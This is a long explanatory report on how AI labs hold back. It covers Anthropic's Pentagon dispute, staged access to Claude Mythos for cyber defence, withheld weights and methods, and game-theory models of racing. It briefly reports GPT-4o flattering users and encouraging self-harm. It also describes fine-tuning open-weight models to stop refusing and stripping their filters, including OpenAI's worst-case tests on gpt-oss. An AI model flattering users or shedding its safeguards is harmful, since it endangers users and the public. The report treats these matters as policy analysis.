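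The government went much further. On February 27, Hegseth told his department to forbid military contractors and the firms they work with from doing any business with Anthropic. The same day, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* explains that on March 4 Anthropic received two letters, each declaring it a supply chain risk under a different law. The government uses this label for companies that might expose military systems to infiltration or sabotage. According to Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, the government had never before applied it to an American company.

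The Jerusalem Post reported that Anthropic executives said the blacklisting could cost the company billions of dollars. If they were right, the retaliation could cost at least ten times as much as the contract. No one has published a figure for what Anthropic lost. Investors do not seem to have been deterred, since the company's valuation rose from $183 billion in September 2025 to $965 billion in its last private funding round.

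### What OpenAI agreed to

A few hours after Hegseth's order, he and Altman announced that OpenAI's models would replace Claude. OpenAI also has limits, which it calls red lines, against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

However, the contract lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", the kind of wording Anthropic had refused. Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* adds that the limit on autonomous weapons applies only where law or policy requires human control. If the Pentagon relaxed its policy, the limit could weaken too. Anthropic wanted prohibitions that would not depend on the government's rules.

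OpenAI relies more on controlling how the military runs its models. It keeps the models in the cloud, where it runs and updates its own classifiers, and does not install the models on devices such as drones. This gives OpenAI some way to notice violations, which a contractual promise does not. But a classifier that checks one request at a time may be unable to distinguish lawful intelligence work from mass surveillance.

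The Pentagon also wanted fewer refusals from the model itself. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, revealed contract language calling for "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said the phrase came from an early draft and that it had rejected the wording. 凤凰网's *美国防部被曝要求OpenAI提供特别版AI，对军事指令“拒绝率最低”* (2026) reports that a government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later. The Pentagon says no current contract with OpenAI contains the phrase, which leaves open whether an earlier one did.

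### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the two designations separately. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the blacklisting in March and struck down one designation on August 27. She ruled that the government had acted out of a "desire to make a public example out of Anthropic for its 'arrogance'" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). She saw no real basis for believing the company would sabotage its model.

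On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop Claude from doing work the Pentagon considered authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

That reasoning matters to any lab that wants to restrict a government customer, because every lab that trains its model to refuse some requests has the technical ability the judges described. Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive. It also argued that the Pentagon had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic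 Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. The full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' defense work. This restriction is serious but narrower than Hegseth's original order against any commercial activity.

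### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic chose which organizations could use Claude Mythos Preview. It announced the model on April 7, 2026, and did not plan to put it on general sale because of its hacking skill. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a program that gave defenders access first. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

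The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. Anthropic planned to let defenders repair such flaws before attackers had a comparable model. It offered up to $100 million in free usage, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million of output.

By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic then added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledges that verifying, disclosing and fixing flaws had become harder than finding them. Software makers had to do that work, and attackers can use a flaw until it is fixed, no matter who found it first.

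Anthropic has not said how much revenue it gave up, but it began selling a general product, Fable 5, only nine weeks after the Mythos announcement.

Anthropic still offers a restricted version. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that only vetted security and life science organizations can use the current Mythos model, although it is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which anyone can buy. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to look for misuse.

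### OpenAI vets more people

OpenAI had introduced its own program, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February. A week after the Mythos announcement, it said it would expand the program to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. For the most thoroughly vetted users, it also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model that refuses fewer security requests.

The two companies disagreed about who should decide which customers get access. OpenAI wrote that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and wanted identity checks and objective criteria to settle most applications. A lab that picks its own partners might never include a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains widely used software. But an access program with thousands of members gives attackers more accounts to steal and more people to bribe.

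By May, OpenAI had three levels of access. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) shows how they differ, using a published software flaw as an example. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses to write code that exploits the flaw and suggests safer checks. For a vetted defender, the model writes the code for use in a test environment but won't run it against a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber will also run it against a live system if the user is authorized to test that system. Even vetted defenders cannot get help with stealing passwords or attacking other people's systems. From June, individuals using the most permissive models had to protect their accounts against phishing.

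Anthropic has since moved toward OpenAI's approach. In October it opened three tiers of access for qualifying security professionals who apply, and moved the Glasswing members into one of them.

### How far ahead Mythos was

Like a block, staged access is more useful the further the model is ahead of its competitors. A month after the launch, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that many security professionals thought the alarm was overblown. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* had found a significant improvement in carrying out attacks with many steps.

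In June, the research group Epoch AI tried to settle the question by collecting the public evidence. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about two weeks later, was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months.

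These estimates suggest Mythos led GPT-5.5 by roughly four months of ordinary progress, though the intervals overlap. Some early comparisons found no gap because they used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos or tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. At 21 notable organizations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was paying for extensive searches, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used several AI tools on their code. Mythos found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms.

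Anthropic had the strongest reason to restrict Mythos's ability to write attacks. Keeping ordinary users away from the model may have done less to prevent attackers from finding flaws than Anthropic implied in its announcement, because attackers could already search for them with other models.

### When a refused sale goes to a competitor

People who oppose turning customers away often argue that a competitor will make the sale instead. That argument fits facial recognition well, since the police already had specialized suppliers. It also fits Maven, although replacing Google took time, and nobody has measured how much the program lost in the meantime.

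The Pentagon found a replacement for Claude within hours but needed months to install it. On September 10, Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said about 90% of its classified work had moved to other models. He also said Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael had an incentive to say the switch had gone well. Still, the military kept its access to frontier AI, and Anthropic's refusal did not stop it from using AI for surveillance or weapons.

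Anthropic's refusal may have influenced the terms of the sale, because OpenAI announced its red lines during a public argument about them. But Michael also called it a mistake to have been "solely reliant on one model", and the Pentagon now buys from several companies, so the next lab that refuses will be easier to replace.

In China, some of the lost sales went to weaker local models. Anthropic wanted to deny Chinese companies its best model, not to reduce their use of AI, so their switching to weaker models does not defeat its purpose. The restriction fails only if companies evade it or a competitor catches up.

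Mythos is the clearest exception, because in April no other company sold an equally good tool for writing attacks, so customers Anthropic turned away could not buy one elsewhere. By June, however, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to 12 months, and Uren argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) that models anyone can download were already making the restrictions pointless.

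A lab cannot keep such an ability from attackers for good, as Uren rightly says, but Glasswing only needed to give defenders enough time to make repairs. Mythos Preview succeeded 29% of the time on CyScenarioBench, a test of complete attacks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber now scores 61%, and Anthropic's widely sold Opus 5.5 scores 68% with its safeguards off, though the tasks differ between companies and may have changed since the spring. Attackers who can't get a vetted account now have to defeat the safeguards on a public model or find an open-weight model that is good enough.

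A lab that refuses a customer because it thinks the work is wrong will care less about whether a competitor makes the sale instead. Google employees, for example, did not want to help build Maven, even if another company would.

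## Withholding model weights and research findings

Once a lab publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough chips can run the model without the lab's permission, and the lab can't block their requests or see what they use it for.

### What a lab can keep private

The weights are the finished model, and training methods are the data, code and techniques that produced it. A competitor that learns the methods still has to pay for its own training run. Capability results, such as a model's score on a hacking test, show competitors that a capability is possible but not how to build it. Safety research includes ways to test and control models, and evidence that those controls have failed.

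A lab can publish model weights while withholding research findings. People have downloaded Google's open Gemma models more than 900 million times, according to Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, yet Google restricts what its researchers publish about their methods.

Secrecy about methods slows competitors, but it can also hide risks. Suppose a lab discovers a cheap training technique that makes models better at coding but more likely to conceal their mistakes. Keeping the technique secret prevents competitors from copying it, but also prevents outside researchers from studying the side effect or warning anyone.

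### Why nobody can recall published weights

A lab can restart a paused training run, loosen a filter, readmit a customer or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights it has published. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two of OpenAI's releases. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so the company went back to the previous one. That August, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people have since downloaded more than three million times a month. If gpt-oss-120b had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have stopped distributing it but could not have deleted the copies people had already downloaded.

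People who have a model's weights can also switch off any separate filters and fine-tune the model to stop refusing requests, as people have done with thousands of open text models. A license gives the developer little control over this. Amazon's license for its open model Ergo requires users to follow an acceptable-use policy (Paul, 2026, *Amazon launches Ergo*), but Amazon can't see what they do on their own machines.

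A lab can't take back a published method either, but readers need chips, data and skill to turn the method into a model.

As a precaution, a lab can offer the model through its own servers first and publish the weights only if nothing goes wrong. Stability AI tried this in 2022 with its image generator, Stable Diffusion. The weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

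### The staged release of GPT-2

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on text from eight million web pages. It published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it feared people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam, phishing messages and abusive posts.

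OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped that withholding the model would limit how many did so at first and give the field more time to discuss the consequences. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and was not sure it was right.

In May, OpenAI adopted a staged release. It published larger versions one at a time and shared the unreleased ones with selected partners.

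| Month in 2019 | Parameters in the version released | Share of the full model |
|---|---:|---:|
| February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% |

OpenAI had originally given the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but nobody had published a full-size copy. An undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich had announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he would publish his copy on July 1 unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to, but he later decided against it.

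Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own version of OpenAI's model a few days after the August release. *OpenGPT-2* reports that the two had no previous experience with language models. They adapted another team's published code for a similar model, Grover, and rebuilt the missing dataset by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Google provided the cloud computing for the training, worth about $50,000. On most tests, their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's.

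OpenAI published the full GPT-2 in November, although other developers had released larger models since August. It kept to its schedule to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

OpenAI reported that readers rated the full GPT-2 model's writing 6.91 out of 10 for credibility and the half-size version's 6.72, so releasing the full model added little risk. One group of partners had fine-tuned GPT-2 to write extremist propaganda, which showed that misuse was possible, but OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Staging the release may have prevented some misuse, or few criminals may have wanted GPT-2. Low demand seems more likely, because smaller versions had been free to download for months.

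OpenAI's full report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), concludes that staged release mainly affects attackers with few or moderate resources. It also describes a difficulty for any lab deciding this alone. Before announcing GPT-2, OpenAI didn't know whether other labs would soon publish something similar. Afterward, it mostly couldn't find out how close others were to replicating the model, because they kept their unpublished work private too.

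OpenAI never released GPT-2's training data, and OpenWebText, a substitute created by Brown graduate students, took its place. People downloaded OpenWebText about 1.2 million times in February 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023). OpenAI itself benefited from the dataset when it built its detector for GPT-2's writing on RoBERTa, a model Facebook had developed using OpenWebText.

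Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that the staged release of GPT-2 hadn't been particularly useful because the model was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a precedent (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019). It already had, since Grover's developers had adopted a similar approach.

### OpenAI delays an open model

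OpenAI didn't publish the weights of another language model until 2025, and it postponed that release twice. Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* (2025) reports that in June Altman attributed the delay to "something unexpected and quite amazing", which would make it a delay to improve the product rather than an act of restraint.

In July, a week before the new launch date, Altman postponed the model again to run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). He wrote that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (quoted in Gizmodo, 2025). OpenAI released gpt-oss on August 5, about three weeks late.

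OpenAI had tried to find out how dangerous other people could make gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues imitated an attacker with at least a million dollars to spend on computing. They trained the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and then to get better at biology and hacking. The retrained model was still less capable overall in these areas than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "high" risk level. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

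OpenAI couldn't fix gpt-oss after release, so it gave more weight than before to how much the model would add to the harm people could already do with other models. This is a sensible way to judge one release, but it works poorly as a rule for the whole industry, because each developer could publish a model slightly more dangerous than the last and the total danger would keep growing. OpenAI's tests also used the training methods of 2025, and attackers will still have the weights when better methods exist.

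### Meta's partial retreat

Meta used to be the most prominent American advocate of open weights. In *Llama 2* (2023), the paper introducing one of its early open models, it argued that collaboration would make such models "better and safer". It later kept its Muse Spark models closed.

In October 2026, Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters. *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) treats this as a change of direction. But Meta kept its stronger new model, Muse Wonder, closed. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said that for security and performance reasons the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology.

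Meta's retreat is only partial, because it still publishes weights but holds back its best model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that the open model received extra safety training and met the company's thresholds for release. The license limits commercial use.

Other companies have published stronger models. In October, the French company Mistral released Large 4, which has about a trillion parameters, and on December 1 Amazon released Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion. Amazon (2026) compared Ergo with other open models on nine public benchmarks. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored highest on eight. Ergo came first on the ninth and on all three of Amazon's own tests.

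The best open models trail the best closed ones by some months. An American lab that withholds its weights can therefore keep people from downloading its newest capabilities, but it can't keep them from getting another capable model.

### Google DeepMind's embargo

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish, citing seven current and former scientists there (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). The lab now held "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," one researcher said (quoted in Slashdot, *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, 2025). Google researchers published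 the transformer, a network design, in 2017. OpenAI built its GPT models on it (Xataka On, *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*).

Google's reported motive for the embargo was commercial, so the embargo is weak evidence of restraint, even if it slows competitors. Most forms of restraint reduce a lab's lead, but secrecy about methods protects it. A lab therefore needs little encouragement to keep its methods secret, and may need more to publish its safety findings.

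Restrictions meant to protect methods can also suppress unfavorable findings. Researchers told the Financial Times that DeepMind had held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. That spring, Google also released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety report that normally accompanies a new model. Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI had been weeks late with its report on another product. In August, 60 British lawmakers accused DeepMind of breaking its safety pledges (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*).

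Contracts can keep employees quiet too. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that DeepMind staff in London complained in November 2026 that their contracts stopped them from speaking publicly about AI. Google replied that it doesn't apply the restriction to former employees and has changed the contracts of new ones, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). The older contracts remain in dispute.

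### How quickly methods spread

OpenAI introduced its first GPT model in 2018, a year after Google published the transformer. The Brown students published their copy of GPT-2 six months after OpenAI's paper appeared. By May 2024, anyone could train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for $20, according to *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024).

Training a frontier model costs far more, but a rich company can still catch up quickly. Paul reports that Amazon built the training infrastructure for Ergo in 11 months.

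In the GPT cases, a paper had already explained the main idea, so these cases show how fast people copy a published method, but not how long a lab can keep an unpublished one to itself. A six-month embargo delays copying by six months at most. The delay is shorter if another lab finds the method independently, or if researchers who leave because they can't publish take it with them. Even so, where the leading companies are only a few months apart, six months of secrecy could protect a lab's whole lead.

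### Learning from a model's answers

Competitors can also learn from a model through distillation, which means training their own models on its answers. They need access to the model, but not its weights, its training code or a paper about it. If the answers include worked solutions, the competitor's model can learn the steps as well as the results.

Labs that sell access to a model find it hard to stop other developers from using its outputs to copy it. The fraudulent accounts that Anthropic attributed to three Chinese developers averaged only about 670 exchanges with Claude each. A busy programmer could easily have that many, so a lab has to look for patterns across accounts. The number of accounts suggests that the developers tried hard to copy Claude, but it doesn't measure how much their own models improved.

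A lab can make distillation harder by hiding the model's intermediate reasoning, closing suspicious accounts or blocking requests that look like attempts to copy the model. Publishing the weights would defeat all these measures, since anyone could then generate as many answers as their chips allowed.

Secrecy about methods is still useful, because distillation copies a model's capabilities more readily than it reveals how the developer built it. A competitor could nearly match a model already on sale and still not know how to build the next one.

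### Scrutiny without publishing everything

Openness lets outsiders find problems that a lab has missed or would prefer not to mention. Some of this work, such as tracing the internal calculations behind an answer or testing whether fine-tuning can undo a safeguard, requires the weights. Casper and colleagues point out that when the Chinese developer DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model, independent safety researchers could study a model close to the frontier.

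Defenders may also need the weights. Cohen argued in 2019 that withholding GPT-2 did more to slow research on countermeasures than to prevent replication, because such models were the best tools for detecting the fake text they generated (MIT Technology Review).

Open weights also increase competition and make customers less dependent on a few labs. Companies can run Amazon's Ergo on their own hardware and adapt it with their own data, as Millward (2026) explains in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*. If Amazon raised its prices or stopped serving these companies, they would still have the model.

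A lab can publish many of its safety findings without publishing its weights or its best training methods. OpenAI predicted in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less in general but make it more important to share research on safety, policy and standards. Wallace and colleagues published the results of the gpt-oss tests and a general account of how they had made the model more dangerous, but kept the dangerous version private.

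Selective publication preserves some scrutiny, but it doesn't help competition, and it lets the lab choose what outsiders learn. If the researchers' account of DeepMind is accurate, a lab may withhold a finding because it is embarrassing, even when publishing it would help nobody build a stronger model. A lab could guard against this by promising, before it knows the result of a safety study, to publish the study.

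Developers can publish a model's weights and still withhold details of how they trained it. Casper and colleagues note that developers often don't report how much training data they filtered out, which makes it hard to work out why filtering works in some models and fails in others.

A lab can also give outside researchers private access to a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. OpenAI's partners produced much of the evidence on how convincing the model's writing was and how extremists might use it. But OpenAI had to negotiate each agreement in detail, and *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* warns that every additional partner makes a leak more likely.

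## How competitors respond

Every restraint described so far leaves competitors free to carry on. If they do, the lab that held back may have made AI development safer, or it may only have let a competitor take its place.

### The argument against going first

The usual argument against holding back alone assumes that rivals will not slow down when one lab does, and that a rival that gains ground will be less careful than the lab it overtakes. Critics conclude that restraint raises the risk the lab wants to reduce.

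Testing the first premise would require a case in which one lab slowed down by choice and a rival had no separate reason to do the same. If the rival had just had an accident or run short of chips, its slowdown would be weak evidence of imitation. Testing the second premise requires comparing how labs treat models of similar capability, including which safeguards they finish before release, and finding out whether a lab becomes more or less careful once it takes the lead.

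Even if both premises are true, the conclusion depends on the size of each effect. Suppose, using invented figures, that a careful lab has a 60% chance of being first to build some dangerous kind of model, and a 4% chance of causing a disaster if it is. If its rival is first instead, the chance of disaster is 6%. The overall risk is 4.8%. If a pause cuts the careful lab's chance of being first to 50% and changes nothing else, the overall risk rises to 5%. But if the lab also uses the pause to cut its own risk from 4% to 3%, the overall risk falls to 4.5%. Critics would need to show that, in reality, a pause adds more risk by making the rival more likely to be first than it removes by making the careful lab safer.

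*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the first premise, arguing that racing makes opponents more likely to race. A lab that refuses to slow down because its rivals are racing may therefore be part of the reason they are racing.

### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of the problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

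Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is 0.3 ahead, and enmity is 0.5, meaning each team values a safe win by the other half as much as its own. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the rival can win only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, which makes winning worth just under 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, so the rival has no reason to undercut the leader. It would have one if the leader were any more careful. The leader therefore settles on a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster.

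The model doesn't include pauses, but one can treat a pause as a loss of capability. If the leader loses a third of its lead by pausing, its safety level falls to 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 0.4, and the chance of disaster rises to 60%. If it loses its whole lead, neither team takes any precautions and disaster is certain. But if the pause lasts until the rival is 0.3 ahead, the chance of disaster returns to 40%.

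This result gives reason to fear close races, but it doesn't support the premise that the rival is less careful. The teams differ only in capability, so it makes no difference which one leads. The effect of holding back also depends on which team does it. When the second-place team slows down, the leader gets further ahead and can be more careful without losing its lead.

Reducing enmity also helps. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.25, the leader's safety level would be 0.8. More competitors usually make things worse. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.6 and enmity is at its maximum of 1, the average chance of disaster is 80% with two teams and 90% with five. If neither of two teams knows its own capability or the other's, the chance is 70%. Armstrong and colleagues use the term "information hazard" for the extra danger that comes from knowing more.

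The teams run a single race with one winner and cannot respond to each other over time, whereas real labs sell one model after another and can watch what their competitors do.

### When rivals slow down too

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, looked for conditions under which companies would be careful in the expectation that others would be careful too. The three worked at OpenAI at the time. They identify five factors that make this more likely:

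- The companies trust each other.
- They all gain a lot if everyone is careful.
- A company that is careful alone loses little.
- A company that takes advantage of another's caution gains little.
- They all lose a lot if nobody is careful.

The third and fourth factors depend on how valuable it is to be first. Askell and colleagues point out that being first may not be very valuable, because a later entrant can build on the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They also ask why drug companies, which also profit from speed, do not race to the bottom on safety. The explanation they find most plausible is that regulation, liability and market pressure make safety failures expensive for the company responsible. These pressures are weaker for AI companies.

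By these standards, competitors are more likely to copy a short, public delay than an open-ended one, because a lab that stops for six weeks limits its losses if nobody follows. Trust is harder to establish, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can see the other's training runs.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh modeled two profit-seeking firms that can speed up, slow down or stop at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, and whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

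Three quantities determine what the firms do: the rate α at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, the rate β at which its profit shrinks with its rival's capability, and the speed of safety research as a fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. Fudenberg and Koh express the danger of racing as a single disaster rate and compare it with two cutoffs.

| Danger of racing | What the firms can sustain |
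|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing, but not lasting joint pacing |
| Between the cutoffs | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing, but not constant racing |

The lower cutoff is the profit growth that the firms give up when both keep pace with safety research instead of racing. Below this cutoff, they would rather accept the danger. The upper cutoff is the growth from its own capability that a firm gives up by slowing down. Above this cutoff, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

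In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a danger level of 0.9, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If the leader slows until its rival catches up and the rival then keeps racing, the leader earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced throughout. If the rival instead slows once the two are level, the leader earns more than it would have by racing. If safety research ran at 0.9 of top speed, the cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so the firms could sustain pacing at a much lower level of danger.

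Secrecy makes pacing harder in this model. If a firm can hide a new AI model until deployment, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes speeding up more attractive. Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite effect of information, and the results differ because a firm in this model can respond when it sees its rival speed up. However, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a hidden model is harmless until deployment, which the accidents of summer 2026 contradict.

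*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies trust in a model where a firm that stops cannot start again. It opens with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

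In that model, each firm suspects that the other might be a type that never stops. If trust is low, both firms race to disaster. At moderate trust, they may stop at once or race to disaster. At high trust, two sensible firms are very unlikely to race forever. Better monitoring doesn't always help, because a firm that can quickly see its rival stop may prefer to wait for the rival to stop first.

These results depend on how much the winner gains. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that when the first developer of human-level AI gains a large enough advantage, competitors race no matter how bad the shared disaster would be. In that case, a lab that holds back gives its rivals an opportunity.

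A lab's pause can make its rivals more careful or make them hurry. If the lab pauses publicly, explains what frightened it and can resume before anyone gets far ahead, its rivals have a reason to be careful and little to gain by rushing. They are more likely to hurry if they see little danger and expect the next model to decide the race. Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Claude in 2022 was closer to the second case, because OpenAI could not know that a competitor was holding back, and it hurried to release ChatGPT.

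### The race to the top

Amodei's "race to the top" relies on rivals wanting the same recruits, customers and good press, so it needs no agreement or fear of disaster. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of them drawn by one of its responsible practices, and that rivals who hear this from recruits become more interested in the practice "almost without fail". He also expects rivals to adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

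He gives no examples of practices that spread through recruits, so outsiders can't check how often this happens. The closest public case is Amodei's promise, in his essay of September 12, 2026, to admit embedded evaluators. Within a day, Altman called such evaluators a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Amodei adds that the White House accord later that month advocated similar steps across the industry.

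Altman's reply is good evidence that a rival will copy a visible practice that is fairly easy to adopt. It is weaker evidence that a rival would copy a decision to slow down. A company can let evaluators in without delaying a model, and recruits who like that policy may still prefer to work where the best models are.

Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic tries to lead in capabilities to gain more influence over safety, which pushes its rivals to compete in both. He considers even what Anthropic regards as the best safety practices "woefully inadequate", so he thinks better practices do not justify a faster capabilities race. Amodei concedes part of this, writing that the leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards but that being ahead also accelerates the field.

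He also says the method works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. Mowshowitz emphasizes this point because it means Anthropic could fall back to second place and still influence its rivals. If it slowed down voluntarily, it would lose some influence but also add less pressure to the race.

Mowshowitz's smaller doubt is that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice because they think the company wants to hear it. Rivals may then overestimate how much recruits care. He thinks the effects are usually good anyway. But if he is right about the candidates, rivals may lose interest in the practice once they notice that it doesn't affect whom they can hire.

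### Promises that depend on competitors

A lab can write its expectations about rivals into its safety framework. Anthropic's original framework, published in September 2023, defined levels of capability and the safeguards that each required. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes a passage saying that the framework "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety work fell behind. That promise depended on the state of Anthropic's own models and safeguards.

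Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment on February 24, 2026. An executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy added an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors", which is still listed in the contents of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8.

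The revision is evidence for the first premise, at least as Anthropic saw things. The company had publicly promised to pause, and after more than two years it decided that its rivals' behavior made the downsides of keeping that promise too great. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* credits the company with some integrity for saying so openly instead of quietly breaking the promise later.

Anthropic still commits to delay, but only if it believes it is ahead and the danger is serious. The first condition makes some sense, because a lab that is behind cannot hold back the frontier by stopping. But when the leading companies are only a few months apart, each can honestly believe that another is ahead, so if every lab adopted Anthropic's rule, they might all continue despite serious danger.

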